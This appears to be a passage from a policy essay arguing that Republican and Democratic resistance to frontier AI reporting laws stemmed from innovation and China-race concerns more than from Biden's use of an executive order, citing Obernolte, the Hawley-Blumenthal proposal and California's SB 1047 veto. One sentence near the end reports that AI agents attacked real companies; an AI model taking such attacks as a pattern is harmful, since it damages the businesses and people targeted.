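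Obernolte's record suggests that the legal method of requiring reports did matter to some Republicans. In June 2024 he questioned Commerce Secretary Raimondo about using the Defense Production Act to compel them. Two years later he introduced a bill that would make developers publish them. He may have changed his mind about the danger, or he may have objected to a president demanding reports under a defense law rather than to reporting itself.

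His bill also shows that the damage was not permanent, and it was not the first Republican effort after the revocation. In September 2025, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to submit advanced models to a federal evaluation program before deploying them. Their proposal went much further than anything in section 4.2(a).

Some opposition to AI regulation also had little to do with Biden's use of an executive order. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the Trump administration's policy as an effort to win the AI race, particularly against China, by removing rules it considered burdensome. A reporting law passed by Congress would have faced the same objection. The Republican platform's complaints that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas were not about executive power either.

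California provides the best evidence for this reply, because Democrats controlled its government and its legislators used the ordinary process to pass SB 1047. Eight of the state's Democratic members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom opposing the bill and calling the concerns behind it hypothetical, and Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it. Resentment of Biden's order cannot explain their opposition. Newsom and OpenAI came to support stricter rules after AI agents attacked real companies.

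The order may still have delayed a federal reporting law by making Republicans reluctant to support one associated with Biden. But Congress had passed no frontier AI safety law before October 2023 either, so such a bill would also have had to overcome the industry lobbying and fear of China that stopped or weakened other bills.
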